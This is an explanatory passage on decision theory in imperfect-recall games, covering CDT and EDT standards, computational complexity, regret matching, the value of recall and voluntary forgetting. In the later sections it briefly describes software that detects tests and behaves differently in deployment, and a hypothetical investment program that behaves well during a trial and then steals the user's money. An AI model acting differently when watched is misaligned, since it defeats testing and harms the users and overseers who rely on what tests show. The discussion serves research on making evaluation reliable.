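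Every ex ante optimal plan passes both tests, CDT with thirding and EDT with halfing. The game in which "left, right, X" pays 5 and "right, Y" pays 1 separates all three standards. Its first information set also offers a third action that always pays 0. A plan to take that action and then X passes CDT with thirding, because the player needs both a left and a right to earn the 5, so changing a single action cannot help her. The plan fails EDT with halfing, because tossing a coin between left and right at every visit would earn 5/4 on average.

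For each standard, the table gives a plan from this game that meets that standard but no stricter one. The other columns show how hard it is to meet the standard in one-player games, according to *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* and *Imperfect-Recall Games*.

| Standard | Example | Payoff | Difficulty, tiny error allowed | Difficulty, moderate error allowed |
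|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ex ante optimal | Coin between left and right, then X | 5/4 | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| EDT with halfing | Right, then Y | 1 | PLS-complete* | P* |
| CDT with thirding | Third action, then X | 0 | CLS-complete | P |

\* If the number of actions at each information set has a fixed limit.

P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proof of "yes" that quickly, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest of them. In the entries for ex ante optimality, the yes-or-no question is whether any plan reaches a given payoff. PLS contains searches for a solution that none of a given list of small changes can improve. CLS contains similar searches over continuous quantities, such as climbing a smooth hill until the ground is level.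 Computer scientists believe that CLS problems are easier than the hardest PLS problems, and that NP, PLS and CLS all contain problems harder than any in P.

If no error is allowed, deciding whether any plan reaches a given payoff is complete for the class ∃ℝ, which is at least as hard as NP. This class contains questions about whether any real numbers satisfy given polynomial equations and inequalities.

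*Imperfect-Recall Games* proves that finding the best plan is NP-hard even in games with no chance moves and a single information set that the player visits at most twice. The driver's problem fits this description, but he has only two actions, so he just has to maximize a polynomial in one variable. *Simplifying imperfect recall games* (2025) notes that one-player games can be solved in polynomial time if they have A-loss recall, a milder kind of forgetting that a player can make up for by consulting her plan.

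Removing the chance moves makes little difference because an absentminded player can simulate a coin flip. Suppose she goes left or right twice without knowing which turn she is making. "Left, right" leads to one game and "right, left" to another, both with positive payoffs, while going the same way twice gives a payoff of zero. If she goes left with probability t each time, she reaches each game with probability t(1 − t), so the two are equally likely. Her best choice is t = ½ whatever the games contain.

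In games where several players can forget, Nash equilibria and equilibria based on EDT may not exist. Deciding whether a game has one is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, so it would probably stay hard even for a computer that could solve NP problems instantly. An equilibrium based on CDT always exists, and finding one is PPAD-complete, so it is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an ordinary game without forgetting.

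*Imperfect-Recall Games* ends with the question of whether these results make causal reasoning more suitable for agents with limited computing power. The results do give such an agent a reason to use it, but an easily found plan may be arbitrarily worse than the best one. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* also proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether any plan that passes CDT with thirding reaches a given payoff. So an agent who can justify the best plan from inside the problem may still have no practical way to distinguish it from the other plans she could justify.

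Whether an error counts as small also depends on when it is measured. Suppose a plan leads to some decision only one time in a thousand, and the action it prescribes there lowers the player's payoff by 1. From the start, the mistake lowers her expected payoff by only 0.001, which she might ignore. Once she reaches the decision, it lowers her expected payoff by the full 1. *Imperfect-Recall Games* measures errors from the start, and argues that this suits software and teams, while people may care more about their present situation.

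### Searching for a plan

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, tested several methods on 61 decision problems they generated. Gurobi, a commercial program that guarantees the best plan if it finishes, failed on all but tiny problems. They therefore looked for plans that pass CDT with thirding. The obvious method is gradient descent, which repeatedly shifts the plan a little in the direction that improves the payoff fastest. A family of methods called regret matching usually found such plans much faster than gradient descent, often by orders of magnitude, and their payoffs were at least as high.

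Regret matching keeps a running score for each action. In each round, it uses the slope of the payoff to measure how much better each action would do than the current plan, and adds the result to that action's score. It then plays the actions in proportion to their scores, treating negative scores as zero.

The driver's problem is small enough to work through by hand. If he starts at p = 1/2, the slope of his payoff, 4 − 6p, is 1. Continuing scores 0.5 and exiting scores −0.5, so he next tries p = 1. The slope there is −2, which adds 2 to the exiting score and nothing to the continuing score. The scores are now 0.5 for continuing and 1.5 for exiting, so p falls to 1/4. The next values are 0.731, 0.663 and 0.667, close to the best plan of 2/3. Each adjustment uses only what he would gain by changing his action at a single visit, multiplied by the expected number of visits. In this problem,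 repeated causal reasoning therefore leads him to the plan he would have made in the bar. In a problem with several acceptable plans, it might lead him to a worse one.

### Agents that forget by design

Human forgetting is hard to model because nobody can predict what a person will forget, but programmers can specify what a program forgets. These papers give several reasons for doing so. A medical program that looks for blood donors may need to delete the records of the people it rejects. A recommendation system may run on thousands of phones that cannot communicate during the day. If all the phones follow the same fixed rule, they show the same content and the operator learns little, so they should randomise, as the driver does.

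Another reason is testing. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and behaved differently on the road. A tester who wants to learn how a program will act in the real world therefore has to keep the program from knowing whether it is in a simulation. Tewolde and colleagues point out that the program must also forget any earlier simulations.

The best-established use of imperfect recall is in poker. The full game is too large for a computer to analyse, so researchers solve a simplified version in which the player forgets unimportant details of earlier rounds, which leaves room to model the current round in more detail. According to *Imperfect-Recall Games*, such models were a key part of the first programs to beat the best human players at no-limit Texas hold'em. A player of the real game could remember everything, so the puzzles about position arise only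 in the simplified model.

### What remembering is worth

In *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024) define the value of recall as a player's payoff with perfect recall divided by her payoff without it. Perfect recall restores everything she once knew or did, but does not reveal anything she never observed. In one of their games, the best plan yields 2/3 with forgetting and 3/2 with perfect recall. She would get 2 if she could also see a chance move that is hidden from her, but they do not count that extra gain as a benefit of memory.

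The same definition applies to three of the earlier problems.

| Problem | Best payoff with forgetting | Best payoff with recall | Value of recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The absentminded driver | 4/3 | 4 | 3 |
| The patient who needs exactly one pill | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| The player who must name the coin's face | 3 | 7/2 | 7/6 |

Berker and colleagues prove that if a single player follows her best plan, any loss from forgetting comes from absentmindedness, as for the driver and the patient, or from chance, as for the player with the coin. If the game involves neither, she loses nothing by forgetting her own moves.

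The value of recall has no upper limit in general. Suppose that home is at the last of ten identical exits and every other outcome is worth nothing. A driver who remembers always gets home. A forgetful driver does best by continuing with probability 0.9 at each exit and gets home on about 3.9% of trips, so the value of recall is about 26. Calculating the value of recall is NP-hard even for one player, and so is deciding which memories to restore when only some can be restored.

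When other players are involved, a better memory can make everyone worse off. In Berker and colleagues' example, Alice considers letting an investment program called Bobble manage her money after a free trial. If Bobble misbehaves during the trial, the game ends and Alice gets a small compensation. If it misbehaves afterwards, it takes her money. If Bobble cannot tell whether the trial is over, it behaves well both times, because misbehaving would probably end the game during the trial. If it could remember the trial, it would behave well until the trial ended and then take the money. Alice would foresee this and refuse to use Bobble, so both would lose the profits.

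Berker and colleagues find that recall can appear to hurt even a lone player if she settles for a plan that merely passes a test such as CDT with thirding. They regard this as a defect of the test, since she could always ignore what she remembers, and they propose stricter tests that avoid it.

### Choosing what to forget

Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, let players decide whether to forget. A player can take a pill once, either to erase chosen memories or to prevent herself from remembering something she is about to learn. She remembers taking it, and the other players see her take it. In the model, the pill merges some of her later information sets.

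One of their applications is a problem the economist Kenneth Arrow described. A buyer wants to inspect information before paying for it, but once he has seen it he has no reason to pay. With the pill, the seller can show him the information on the understanding that he will forget it if he refuses to buy. Schlegel and Sun describe similar benefits in bargaining, where a player who forgets past offers cannot use them to build a reputation for toughness.

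The pill is useful because other people respond to it. A lone player could only lose by merging her information sets, since she could already choose to act the same way in all of them. The others must also believe that she has forgotten. Schlegel and Sun suggest running programs on secure hardware that lets outsiders verify which code is running and that the code deletes its secrets afterwards. They acknowledge that researchers have broken into such hardware, for example by observing how a program uses the computer's memory. If a buyer's program kept a hidden copy of the information, the buyer would have no reason to pay, which is Arrow's original problem.
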